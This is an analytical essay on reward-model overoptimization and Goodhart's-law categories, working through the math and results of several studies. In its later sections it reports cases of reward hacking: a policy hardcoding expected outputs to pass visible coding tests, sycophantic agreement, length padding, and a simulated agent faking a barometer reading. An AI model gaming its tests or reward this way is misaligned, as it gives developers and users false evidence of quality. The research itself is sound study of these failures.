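The forecast is nearly right up to a score of 4 and then fails badly, because almost every response that scores 6 is a glitch. About one response in 8,000 scores above 6, so best-of-n with n = 60,000 would easily find such responses. The gold reward rises and then falls, as it did in the 2022 experiment, even though the proxy's only fault is independent noise. Gao and colleagues had allowed for this possibility. A rise and fall in gold reward therefore cannot by itself show that extremal Goodhart occurred.

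*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a stronger result for heavy-tailed noise, where extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Even with a KL penalty, a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the starting policy. With light-tailed error, weakening the penalty lets the best policies become arbitrarily useful. The paper also reports measurements of reward models, whose tails were consistent with the light-tailed case. That is reassuring about the limit of very strong optimization, but less so about the range developers work in. In the glitch example, which is also light-tailed, the expected gold reward starts to rise again just above a score of 6 but does not regain its earlier peak until about 75.

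Dependence between the noise and the goal complicates matters further. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, first take a goal and an error that are jointly normal but correlated. The shrinkage factor becomes

(Var(gold) + c) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise) + 2c)

where c is their covariance. The relation is still a straight line, so correlated normal noise can change the slope but cannot produce a rise followed by a fall. They then construct a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is small. In that case optimizing the proxy drives the goal to its minimum, and it does so faster when the tail is lighter, the reverse of what one would expect from independent noise. To forecast the gold reward under strong selection, a researcher would need to know the noise's distribution in the far tail and how it depends on quality. A correlation measured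 on ordinary responses supplies neither.

### Selecting among normal variables

Researchers have also tried to derive overoptimization curves from information theory. Several had observed in experiments that reward grows roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that this is an upper bound on the gain whenever the reward under the starting policy has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Errors in the proxy then lower the gain in gold reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the bound with an exact value for the best policy under a KL penalty, which depends on the KL divergence in both directions. The two results agree when the reward is normal with the same variance before and after optimization.

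Both apply to any reward, including a perfect one. Optimizing the gold reward directly could also produce the nearly straight first part of the 2022 curves, so that shape is not a sign of regressional Goodhart. Only the slope can carry information about the noise.

Aouad and colleagues add the missing ingredient, which is how much a finite set of comparisons can reveal about quality. Their model treats gold rewards as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. A data set of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses, and for every other response the best guess remains the average. A policy can therefore do no better than choose the best response that appears in the data and suits the prompt. The largest of N normal variables exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N) in expectation, and the KL budget K imposes its own ceiling. Together these give

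gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. They also construct data sets and proxies that reach this order of growth, so the gain scales roughly as √min(log M, K). Random errors in the preference labels change the constants but not the order.

The practical advice is to increase the KL budget in step with log M. A smaller budget misses some of the available gain, while a larger one risks overoptimization. Under this law, further gains require much more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M only from 2.5 to 3.6.

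To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues built their largest data set from 1,000 prompts with 300 pairs of responses each, and used fewer prompts for the smaller ones. They evaluated the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt. For each proxy they found the n at which the average gold reward peaked, and then fitted the height of the peak against M. These are the results for the smallest proxy, with 0.6 billion parameters, when the labels contained no noise:

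| Peak gold reward grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The fits clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. They do not distinguish √log M from log M for this proxy, as the difference is far from statistically significant. With noisy labels, where about a third differed from the gold model's ranking, log M fitted slightly better, at 0.954 against 0.951. Such close results are expected, because each fit has a free intercept and slope, and the two fitted curves differ by only about 4 percent of their total rise over this range of M. For the proxies with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and noiseless labels, √log M fitted significantly better. The results were similar when a reweighting of the sampled responses, which imitates KL-penalized reinforcement learning, replaced best-of-n.

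The law seems to hold even when its assumptions are somewhat violated. Aouad and colleagues found that the gold scores for all four test prompts they examined were skewed, with a longer tail of low scores than a normal distribution has. The concave proxy curves of 2022 also imply that high scores are rarer than in a normal distribution, although the models and prompts were different.

This is a success for the kind of model that underlies regressional Goodhart, in which an optimizer selects among normal variables using imperfect information. The theory implied the shape of a curve, and the data could have contradicted it. The theory did not predict the curve's exact values, because two coefficients had to be fitted to the data. The experiments also concern the height of the peak, not the KL budget at which it occurs. That budget depends on p, a quantity the theory introduces for convenience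 and gives no way to measure. The success also can't be credited to the category itself, which played no part in the derivation.

### Whether a steady shortfall is Goodhart's law

One objection to the category is that it doesn't fit Goodhart's law, which concerns a regularity that collapses under pressure. In the normal model the regularity holds, and an extra point of proxy score adds as much expected gold reward at n = 1,000 as at n = 10. A scout who picks basketball players by height gets better players on average by picking taller ones, though not the best player available. On this view, regressional Goodhart is only the observation that imperfect measures give imperfect results, and the taxonomy should have three categories.

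Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy. Correlation, one common measure of that relationship, does collapse under selection. In the equal-variance example, it falls from 0.71 over all responses to 0.25 among the top thousandth by proxy score. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that for normal variables the correlation goes to zero as the threshold rises, even if the error is correlated with the goal. They call this case "benign" because the goal still increases with the threshold.

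The objector is right that correlations shrink in a narrow slice of the data. Height predicts little among basketball players who are all about seven feet tall, but being tall still helps them play. The slope stays the same, and so does the scatter of gold rewards around it, so regressional Goodhart in its normal form doesn't make the proxy a worse guide to which response to choose.

Stronger selection makes the proxy a worse guide to how good the chosen response is. In the example, the proxy overstates the gold reward by 1.09 at n = 10 and by 3.02 at n = 60,000. A developer who approves a model once its proxy score passes some threshold will therefore overestimate its quality more the harder the model has been optimized. This error results from using the measure as a target, so the category belongs in a list of Goodhart effects.

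If regressional Goodhart means normal noise, it implies a definite slope and a gold reward that never declines, which the 2022 curves contradict. Broadening the definition to any independent noise can accommodate those curves, as in the glitch example, but the category then no longer implies a slope or even a direction.

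## Extremal Goodhart: smooth decline, sudden break and the retraining forecast

Regressional Goodhart cannot make the gold reward fall when the noise is normally distributed, so Gao and colleagues attributed the falls they measured, and most of β, to extremal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant had divided extremal Goodhart into two sub-models, model insufficiency and change in regime. The first seems to predict a smooth decline in the gold reward, and the second a sudden break.

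### A bend and a break

In model insufficiency, one relation between proxy and goal holds everywhere, but the regulator has learned a simplified version of it. For example, a machine-learning algorithm may fit a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed range. Selecting on that fit then moves the system into a range where the missing terms are large.

Manheim and Garrabrant write this as M = G + G′ and leave the error G′ unspecified. To get a curve out of it, one has to choose an error. The simplest choice is a squared term, G′ = bM², which gives G = M − bM². If the average proxy score also grows in proportion to d, so that M = sd, the gold reward is

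R(d) = sd − bs²d² = d(α − βd), with α = s and β = bs²

This is the best-of-n law. Suppose b is 0.15 and proxy scores are normal with a standard deviation of one. At a score of 1, the squared term takes away only 0.15, so someone who had seen only ordinary responses could easily mistake the relation for a straight line. At a score of 3.3 it takes away half of the apparent gain, and the curve peaks there, at d = 2.5 or n of about 1,400. (The calculation ignores the spread of scores around their average, which moves the peak only slightly.)

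The derivation was made in hindsight. Neither Manheim and Garrabrant nor Gao and colleagues give it, and anyone who already knows the law can choose assumptions that lead to it. It is also weak evidence for model insufficiency, since the first two terms of the power series for almost any smooth curve that starts at zero and bends downward have the form d(α − βd). The sub-model does not fix the sign of the missing term, so the gold reward could just as well bend upward. The derivation also cannot produce the reinforcement-learning law, because no sum of whole powers of d equals d log d.

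In a change in regime, the goal jumps when the proxy passes a threshold. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance. Under best-of-n, however, the measured curve doesn't jump at the threshold.

Suppose proxy scores are again normal with a standard deviation of one. The gold reward equals the proxy score when that score is at most 3, and is 2 points lower otherwise. A share p of responses, about one in 740, scores above 3, so the best of n responses does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

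| n | d | Chosen responses above the threshold | Average proxy score | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1% | 1.54 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 13% | 2.51 | 2.25 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 74% | 3.24 | 1.76 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 100% | 3.85 | 1.85 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 100% | 4.27 | 2.27 |

The chosen response crosses the threshold only some of the time, so the jump becomes a slope spanning more than a tenfold increase in n. Averaging over prompts smooths the curve further. If thresholds vary between prompts, and the share of prompts past their threshold grows in proportion to d², then the average loss is also proportional to d² and the average follows the best-of-n law, even though the relation jumps on every prompt.

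Either sub-model can therefore produce the smooth 2022 curve, and a visible break would also have fitted the category. The shape of an average curve cannot refute extremal Goodhart or show which sub-model applies. A plot of gold reward against proxy score for many responses to one prompt could distinguish the sub-models, because a regime change would appear as a step.

### Expecting a sharp change

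Garrabrant expected a more abrupt change than Gao and colleagues found. In *Embedded Agency*, he and Demski write that the sharp change comes "often with little or no warning", and that the proxy may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimization. They also give a rough order in which the four kinds appear as optimization grows stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial.

If β measures extremal Goodhart, its effect in the 2022 experiment was visible long before the peak. The loss βd² is present from the start, and with α = 1 and β = 0.2 it already cancels about a quarter of the linear gain at n = 10. Because the curve bends this early, a fit to data up to n = 1,000 could describe the results at n = 60,000. β also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and robustness did not suddenly appear or vanish at any size.

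This counts against the expectation in *Embedded Agency* but does not refute it. Demski and Garrabrant hedged with "often", and they had in mind systems much more capable than a language model of 1.2 billion parameters. A break could also lie beyond the 10 nats that the best-of-n experiment covered. Anyone could make the same defense after any smooth result, however far the data reached, so the expectation needs a stated range before it can be tested.

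"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" gives one quantitative bound in its discussion of extremal Goodhart. It comes from quantilization, a 2015 proposal for limiting how hard a system optimizes. A quantilizer takes a trusted distribution of actions and picks at random from the top fraction f by proxy score. If the proxy's average error on the trusted distribution is at most c, the expected overestimate is at most c/f, because in the worst case all the error sits in that top fraction. The same argument applies to best-of-n, which makes no response more than n times as likely as it was before, so the expected overestimate is at most nc. The bound holds wherever the errors are, but it is extremely loose. With an average error of 0.05 standard deviations and n = 1,000, it allows an overestimate of 50 standard deviations.

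Earlier research had found both smooth and abrupt failures. Gao and colleagues cite a 2020 theoretical paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell on proxies that leave out some of the features that matter, which showed curves very similar to theirs in toy environments. They also cite a study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt from earlier in 2022, which covered a diverse set of reinforcement-learning environments and found phase transitions, abrupt changes at some point along a gradual increase, in some of them. Both papers could have been classified as extremal Goodhart, but that classification would not have predicted which of them the language-model experiment would resemble.

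Part of β may not be a Goodhart effect. Gao and colleagues also fitted the best-of-n form to the proxy's own scores, and found much lower values of β than for the gold reward. The proxy's curve bends because very high scores are rare, since divergence between the proxy and the goal cannot bend the proxy's own curve. The same rarity may partly explain the bend in the gold reward's curve. But the proxy's β was so much smaller that most of the gold reward's β probably has another cause, though the researchers had little confidence in the proxy fits.

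### Newer evidence on the shape

A more general treatment of shape comes from Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They study methods that sample several responses and select among them by proxy score, such as best-of-n, and ask how the average true reward changes as selection gets stronger. Their main conditions are that stronger selection always shifts probability toward higher proxy scores and that the true reward is bounded. They conclude that the average true reward has at most one turning point, which leaves four regimes:

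| Regime | Average true reward as selection gets stronger |
|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises throughout |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls throughout |

The theorem is too strong as stated. In the threshold example above, the average gold reward rises, falls and rises again, and capping the rewards at some high value would satisfy the theorem's conditions without removing the second change of direction. The proof applies a rule about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n. The conclusion does hold for best-of-n if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. That is a substantial restriction because it excludes Manheim and Garrabrant's model of a regime change, in which the true reward rises with the proxy, drops at a boundary and then rises again.

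Even with that restriction, the result is more informative than the category, because it derives the kind of curve from the true reward at each proxy rank, which one can measure. Khalaf and colleagues use the same relation to calculate where the peak lies. They do not need to know whether the errors are regressional or extremal, and the same four regimes apply in both cases.

One of their experiments also had a built-in break. They generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where they reversed the relation. Under best-of-n, the average true reward first rose and then collapsed as n grew. When the reversal covered only the top 5 percent, they compared best-of-n with a softened version that sometimes picks a lower-scoring response. From about n = 50, the softened version, properly tuned, gave a true reward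 about 10 percent higher. At that n, the highest-scoring response in the sample falls in the top 5 percent more than nine times in ten.

An imperfect proxy need not produce a decline. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simplest case, a proxy that overstates the true reward by the same constant for every response. It still ranks responses perfectly, so picking the highest-scoring one never does harm. The shape of any decline depends on how the error relates to the responses that optimization favors.

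In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) give evidence that the type of failure affects the curve. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with PPO in three settings, each with a known weakness in the reward. Depending on the setting, the model could raise its reward by writing longer answers, agreeing with users who were wrong, or gaming the visible tests in a coding task, for instance by hardcoding the expected outputs. In each setting they tracked a separate measure of true performance, such as the share of problems solved on hidden tests. This measure peaked and then declined in all three.

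Proxy and true performance diverged at around step 1,000 in the coding task, at step 3,500 for length and at step 4,000 for agreement. Test gaming also rose more steeply than the other two kinds of exploitation, and its rate leveled off at about 59 percent by step 4,000, while the others were still rising. Beigi and colleagues attribute the late divergence for length to an initial period in which longer answers really were better.

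The two sub-models describe this contrast well. A proxy that learned "longer is better" from ordinary answers goes wrong gradually as answers get longer, as in model insufficiency. Gaming a test is a different way of earning the score, and once the model has found it, passing tests no longer has the same relation to solving problems. One could use the taxonomy to forecast that exploits that are a matter of degree should cause slow declines, while exploits that are a separate trick should cause fast ones. Beigi and colleagues did not set out to test this forecast, and three settings would be too few to do so.

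Even the coding result was a steep climb rather than a jump, and it did less damage than the word "break" suggests. After training, the model gamed 61.3 percent of the coding problems, up from 4.2 percent, but its pass rate on hidden tests was 34.2 percent, still above its starting rate of 28.5 percent. These comparisons plot results against training steps, which do not convert into d, so they cannot show whether either failure follows the 2022 laws. The coding failure could instead belong to Manheim and Garrabrant's causal category, because a model that tampers with a test changes the measure without affecting the goal.

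### The retraining forecast

Gao and colleagues draw only one forecast from the taxonomy's terms, that retraining the reward model should reduce the β part of the loss and leave the α part unchanged. Developers often do this retraining during reinforcement learning, using fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses. Gao and colleagues name only regressional Goodhart in this passage, so the forecast is connected to extremal Goodhart through their interpretation of β.

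The derivation takes three lines. Suppose the policy moves a total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each. Each round covers d/k, so by the reinforcement-learning law it adds

(d/k)(α − β log(d/k))

to the gold reward. Adding up k such rounds gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The difference from a single round over the same distance is βd log k.

This assumes that the coefficients α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, so that k steps of length d/k take the policy exactly d away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues state both assumptions and add that the result can hold only up to some largest k, because the law fails at very short distances.

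The first results column below uses the coefficients from the earlier reinforcement-learning example, α = 1 and β = 0.4, at d = 4.48, the distance where a single round would peak. The second column applies the same two assumptions to the best-of-n law, with α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 2.5. For that law, the sum over k rounds is d(α − βd/k), so the gain over a single round is βd²(1 − 1/k).

| Rounds | Gold reward, reinforcement-learning law | Gold reward, best-of-n law |
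|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.79 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.04 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 3.76 | 2.08 |
| 4 | 4.28 | 2.19 |

Under both laws, each extra round helps less than the one before, but the total grows without limit under the first and never exceeds 2.5 under the second. A researcher who knew only that retraining reduces extremal Goodhart could not have chosen between these columns, because the number comes from the fitted law.

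Both assumptions are doubtful. If the coefficients stayed constant, each round would follow the same hump-shaped curve from a new starting point, and k rounds could take a policy k times as far and gain k times as much. In the reinforcement-learning example, four rounds would then allow a gold reward of 7.2 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 321 nats. This may be too optimistic, since in the 2022 results the larger policy began with a higher gold reward and had less to gain from optimization.

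By holding α constant, Gao and colleagues also assume half of their forecast, that retraining does not change the α part. But developers who retrain usually add comparisons, and more data should reduce random error in the proxy, which would raise the share of its apparent gains that are real. On Gao and colleagues' interpretation of α, retraining could then reduce regressional Goodhart as well.

As for the distances, Gao and colleagues justify adding them by the way KL grew during their training runs, roughly with the square of the number of steps, so that d grew in a straight line. Those runs each used one fixed reward model, which presumably kept pushing the policy in much the same direction. A new reward model may push it in another. If successive rounds move the policy at right angles to one another, the squares of the distances add up instead, each round can cover d/√k, and the total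 becomes

R = √k × d(α − β log d + ½β log k)

Here the α part also grows, by a factor of √k, so four rounds would double it. The claim that retraining helps only with β therefore depends on all the rounds moving in the same direction, which is least likely when the retrained reward model has corrected an error.

### Four rounds of retraining

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi, reports the closest available test. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy over four rounds, using 70-million- and 160-million-parameter proxies and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round they collected the gold model's preferences on 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They used eight random seeds for nearly every setup.

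The arrangements differed in what carried over from one round to the next. The proxy could be trained on all the comparisons so far, a sample of them, or only the newest. The policy could start each round from its initial state, from where it had stopped, or from somewhere in between.

Returning the policy to its starting point and training the proxy on all the data did at least as well as any other arrangement, but its gains shrank after the third round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. In the fourth, it stayed positive at such distances for every way of combining the data. Every arrangement still showed some overoptimization after four rounds.

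Continuing from the last policy, the arrangement closest to the derivation, did worst. The policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold reward no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to falling entropy, because after so much optimization the policy's responses varied too little for further training to improve them. Starting between the last policy and a full reset gave steady improvement on average but did not catch up with the full reset.

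The poor result for continued policies is consistent with the law, although it seems to contradict the forecast. Gao and colleagues divide a fixed distance into k short steps, whereas Wolf and colleagues ran a full-length round each time. With constant coefficients, k full rounds of length D give k times R(D). If the first round goes far enough to make R(D) negative, every repetition makes the total worse. A fair test would have stopped each round early, so that four rounds together covered the distance of one full-length round.

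The successful arrangement doesn't fit the derivation either, because a policy that returns to its starting point does not accumulate distance across rounds. Its gains came from a better proxy, so the coefficients changed between rounds, contrary to the first assumption. The 2022 coefficients describe fixed evaluators. Wahi draws a related distinction between a policy that adapts to a fixed evaluator and one whose evaluator changes in response, and warns against assuming that a defense against one process controls the other.

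Diminishing gains don't confirm the formula, because too many formulas imply them, including the logarithm and 1 − 1/k. Wolf and colleagues discuss a third possibility in an appendix. They describe a theorem in which repeated retraining brings the reward model closer to a stable one at a geometric rate, but note that PPO generally violates one of the theorem's conditions. Four rounds are hardly enough to distinguish these possibilities, and the study does not fit the gold reward against log k, even in its appendices.

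The same experiments provide more evidence about the direction of the forecast. Wolf and colleagues put proxy and gold scores on a common scale and compared their whole distributions. The difference shrank as the policy came to resemble the one that had produced the proxy's training data, then grew again as the two policies diverged. This pattern would be expected if the proxy fails outside its training data. The 2022 paper lacked such a measurement when it linked β to extremal Goodhart.

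Some of the improvement over four rounds could simply reflect more data. A proxy that keeps every comparison has four times as many by the end, and a single round here supplied only about half of the 2,000 that the 2022 proxies had needed to do much better than chance. But proxies trained only on the newest comparisons, with no more data than in the first round, also did much better than the first-round proxy when the policy started afresh. The main difference was that their training responses came from an optimized policy. There is reason for those responses to be more useful than the same number of ordinary ones if the proxy fails on unfamiliar responses, but not if its errors are random noise, equally common everywhere. The result therefore favors the extremal account, but the evidence is limited because this arrangement had only four seeds and optimized responses may differ from ordinary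 ones in other ways.

That forecast gives a direction that depends on the category, and it seems to have been right. But it could have been made without the category's name. Wolf and colleagues explain the benefit of fresh data by distribution shift, the usual machine learning term for when a model is given data unlike its training data, and they do not cite the taxonomy. Developers had also adopted repeated retraining before October 2022, partly because their reward models had been trained on too few high-scoring responses and were unreliable on them.

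The quantitative part of the forecast depends even less on the extremal Goodhart label. Anyone who accepts the reinforcement-learning law and the two assumptions can derive a gain of βd log k by algebra, whatever they think β represents. The size of that gain is the same in any unit of KL divergence, unlike the split between the α part, which retraining cannot help, and the β part, which it can. If four short rounds produced a gain of βd log 4, that would confirm the law and its assumptions but would not show whether the loss had been extremal Goodhart.

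## Causal Goodhart: a distinction the experiments did not measure

Causal Goodhart arises when the regulator intervenes instead of only selecting. Gao and colleagues use the example of answer length. Whether length improves an answer or merely accompanies a good one hardly matters to someone choosing among finished answers, but it matters a great deal once a model learns to write longer ones.

### Three places to intervene

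Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal Goodhart by where the regulator intervenes. The regulator can act on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal. Suppose informativeness makes answers both longer and better, and a developer trains a model to be as informative as possible. Its answers get longer and better, but the remaining differences in length come from wordiness, so length is no longer a guide to which answer is better. In Manheim and Garrabrant's own example, a teacher trains students in general test-taking skills. The students do better on two tests, but their scores on the two probably correlate less than before.

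The regulator can also intervene on an intermediary, a variable on the causal path from the goal to the proxy. If better answers make more points and therefore contain more sentences, the number of sentences lies between quality and length. Requiring every answer to have twenty sentences then largely fixes the length, regardless of quality. In metric manipulation, the regulator changes the proxy itself, as a teacher does by altering grades. A model could do the same by adding blank lines to an answer if length is measured in characters.

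Each intervention removes a source of variation that connected the proxy to the goal. This can happen even if the regulator understands the system perfectly. For example, building many windmills where a correct model shows strong wind may slow the wind there. Selection leaves the old causes in place. The longest of 1,000 ordinary answers is still long for the ordinary reasons, one of which is having more content. Manheim and Garrabrant therefore do not count selection alone as causal Goodhart, even when the regulator overlooks a shared cause.

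### Two worlds with the same data

The length example in the 2022 paper blurs this distinction. Gao and colleagues write that selecting for a high proxy score would give longer answers of no higher quality. But if informativeness causes both length and quality, longer answers are on average more informative, and selecting the longest ones does improve quality.

The example works if informativeness differs between prompts but not among answers to the same prompt, because best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt. Manheim and Garrabrant liken selection at a fixed value of the shared cause to extremal Goodhart. The correlation over all answers can differ from the correlation among answers to the same prompt. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) applied a published length correction to five reward models. Over all answers, the average size of the correlation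 between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models ended with a negative correlation, and in three of those four it was stronger than before the correction.

Even when selecting for length does help, the 2022 measurements could not have shown why. Suppose a reward model scores answers by length alone. In one possible world, length is a by-product of informativeness. Gold reward equals informativeness, and length equals informativeness plus wordiness, where informativeness and wordiness each have a variance of 1. In another, length helps directly. It has a variance of 2, and gold reward equals half the length plus other merits with a variance of ½. If all these variables are normally distributed and the terms in each sum are independent, length and gold reward have the same joint distribution in both worlds.

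| | Length is a by-product | Length helps directly |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of length and gold reward | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Proxy gain, best of 1,000 | 4.58 | 4.58 |
| Gold gain, best of 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Gold gain if every answer grows by 4.58 | 0 | 2.29 |

Best-of-n cannot distinguish these worlds at any n. In both, selection produces a gold gain 2.29 smaller than the proxy gain, and this gap is the regressional loss that the shrinkage formula gives. In the by-product world, padding every answer instead makes the gap 4.58, and the additional 2.29 is the causal loss. If a policy in that world gained half its extra length by favoring informative answers and half by padding, its gold gain would be 1.15.

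By Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, the best-of-n half of the 2022 experiment contained no causal Goodhart. The reinforcement-learning half may have contained some, as part of the gap between the proxy's slope and α. Gao and colleagues plot gold reward against KL divergence and against proxy score, but neither plot shows how a policy came to give longer answers. They expected causal Goodhart to behave like regressional Goodhart. In a footnote, they treat noise as a special case of causal Goodhart because it is correlated with the proxy score but has no causal relation to quality, which makes the two categories overlap by definition. Their expectation also assumes that padding is harmless. If padding makes answers worse, the gold reward falls and β includes part of the causal loss.

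### Editing one feature

Neither paper proposes a measurement that would separate the two categories. The test below is an inference from their definitions, not a published protocol.

A researcher could sample many answers to each prompt from the starting policy and measure how much gold reward rises per extra word among answers to the same prompt. The researcher could then lengthen and shorten some of those answers without changing their content, and measure how much gold reward changes per word. The first slope minus the second is the causal loss for each word that a policy adds by padding. In the by-product world the slopes are 0.5 and 0, and in the other world both are 0.5.

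Both slopes can be measured before any optimization, so they can be used to forecast its results. The researcher runs best-of-n and reinforcement learning until each has raised average length by the same amount. Gold reward under best-of-n should follow the slope from the unedited answers. If gold reward is lower under reinforcement learning, the size of the gap shows how much of the added length was padding. If the slopes differ but the two methods give the same gold reward, reinforcement learning has acted like selection and there is no causal loss.

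The forecast would be exact only if the proxy depended on length alone, because optimization changes other features too. Another weakness is that the gold model might score padded answers higher. The edits would then show no loss even if readers were worse off.

The 2022 data allow a rough comparison of the two methods. At low proxy scores, reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold reward, as padding would produce. But padding would not explain why its gold reward peaked higher. Without edited answers, it is impossible to tell whether either difference is related to causal structure.

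### What edited answers have shown

Researchers have since developed much of the necessary method. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures how a reward model's score changes when a language model rewrites an answer to alter one attribute. Rewriting tends to change other things as well. GPT-4o, for instance, corrects typos without being asked. *RATE* therefore has the model rewrite the new version to restore the original attribute, then compares the scores of the two rewrites, both of which are free of typos.

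To check the method, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. The initial vowel should have no effect on the score, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos they added. The estimates from a simple comparison of average scores, and from comparing originals with single rewrites, became less accurate as the typos increased. On leading reward models, the double rewrite gave a much smaller effect for length than the simple comparison did. They conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of the simple comparison. If so, padding would raise those models' scores less than the correlation suggests. They measured effects only on the proxy and did not test how a policy trained on these scores would behave.

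*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewrites to exaggerate one of five features at a time, including length and jargon, and added three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. Reward models and language-model judges preferred the longer version in 60.1 percent of cases. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4 percent of the time. In the edited pairs, the exaggerated features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's.

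In ordinary training pairs, by contrast, people slightly favored some of the same features. When only one of two answers contained jargon, they chose the one with jargon 54.4 percent of the time. Causal Goodhart calls for comparing an association among ordinary answers with the effect of an edit, and these results come close to allowing that. But the ordinary and edited answers came from different sets of prompts, and the edits sometimes changed the content. For example, the sample "longer" answer about exercise adds a recommended 30 minutes a day and a claim about stress hormones.

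Both groups start from the treatment effect, a standard idea in causal inference, and neither needs the Goodhart categories to define what it measures. The same is true of attempts to build better reward models. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) want a score that would stay the same if an irrelevant feature, such as length, had been different. They consider it too hard to write a half-length version of a given answer, for example, so they train the reward model to produce similar score distributions at every value of the feature.

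They tested this on sycophancy by placing "Yes, you are right" before the preferred answer in 80 percent of training pairs and before the rejected one in the rest. With an ordinary reward model, the trained policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.67 percent of test prompts. Their method reduced this share to 62.64 percent, and a version that evens out the scores separately for preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 19.78 percent.

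Evening out scores is riskier for length. In the by-product world, padding does not affect a perfect reward model's scores, but they still have a correlation of 0.71 with length because informative answers are longer. Forcing those scores to be equal at every length would penalize informativeness. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports scores that barely vary with the length of preferred answers to mathematics problems, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups. That could mean that padding does not affect the scores, or that the model undervalues whatever made the longer answers longer.

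Lamparth and colleagues show what can go wrong when developers act on a correlation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning with either no length penalty or one of two penalty strengths, using four random seeds for each setting. The stronger penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens on average. Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at their starting levels.

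Lamparth and colleagues attribute the change to optimization pressure moving from length to confidence, partly because a length penalty discourages hedging. The shorter answers may also have lost useful working along with the padding, and only edits that preserve content could separate these explanations. Lamparth and colleagues classify such outcomes with their own scheme, based on whether true reward rose or fell and whether other unwanted features changed, both of which can be measured. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting reward biases reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias rather than moved it elsewhere.

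### Whether training selects or intervenes

In theory, reinforcement learning need not be an intervention, although the proposed comparison treats it as one. With a KL penalty, the ideal policy is the starting policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescaled. This makes high-scoring responses more common without changing any of them, so it is a form of selection, just as best-of-n is. But a real network can learn a general tendency, such as writing more, and apply it in responses that the starting policy would almost never have produced.

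The forecasting study by Wang and colleagues suggests that reinforcement learning begins much like selection. Alongside their covariance forecasts, they tested forecasts based on a causal quantity, the drop in score when they deleted a feature and kept the rest of the text. After 200 training steps, the covariance explained 84 percent of the change in length and the deletion measure explained 7 percent. For headers and list markers, the two did about equally well. The difference for length is weaker evidence than it seems, because they could not delete length itself and had to infer its change from the formatting features they could delete.

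There is also evidence that training goes beyond selection. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used similar deletions in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* and found that formatting accounted for 35 percent of the unearned reward in one reinforcement-learning setting but none under best-of-n. The taxonomy does not specify when a trained policy goes beyond selection, so it cannot be used to predict how much causal loss to expect.

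An earlier experiment built explicitly on the causal category shows how much the outcome can depend on the algorithm. Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a dog deciding whether to wear a coat on its walk. The dog can see a barometer and press a button that sets the reading to high without affecting the weather, a case of metric manipulation.

Ashton trained two standard algorithms ten times each with the true air pressure hidden. In all ten of its runs, the deep Q-network (DQN) learned to press the button when the reading was low and to go out without a coat when it was high. The other algorithm, A2C, never learned this, and its average reward was 4.15, compared with 2.05 for DQN. Ashton found A2C's success surprising. The suggested explanation is that A2C learns only from experience gathered under its current policy, while DQN learns from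 a store of past experience that mixes genuine high readings with ones the button produced. Ashton had made causal Goodhart measurable two years before the overoptimization experiment, but the category offered no basis for predicting which algorithm would fail.

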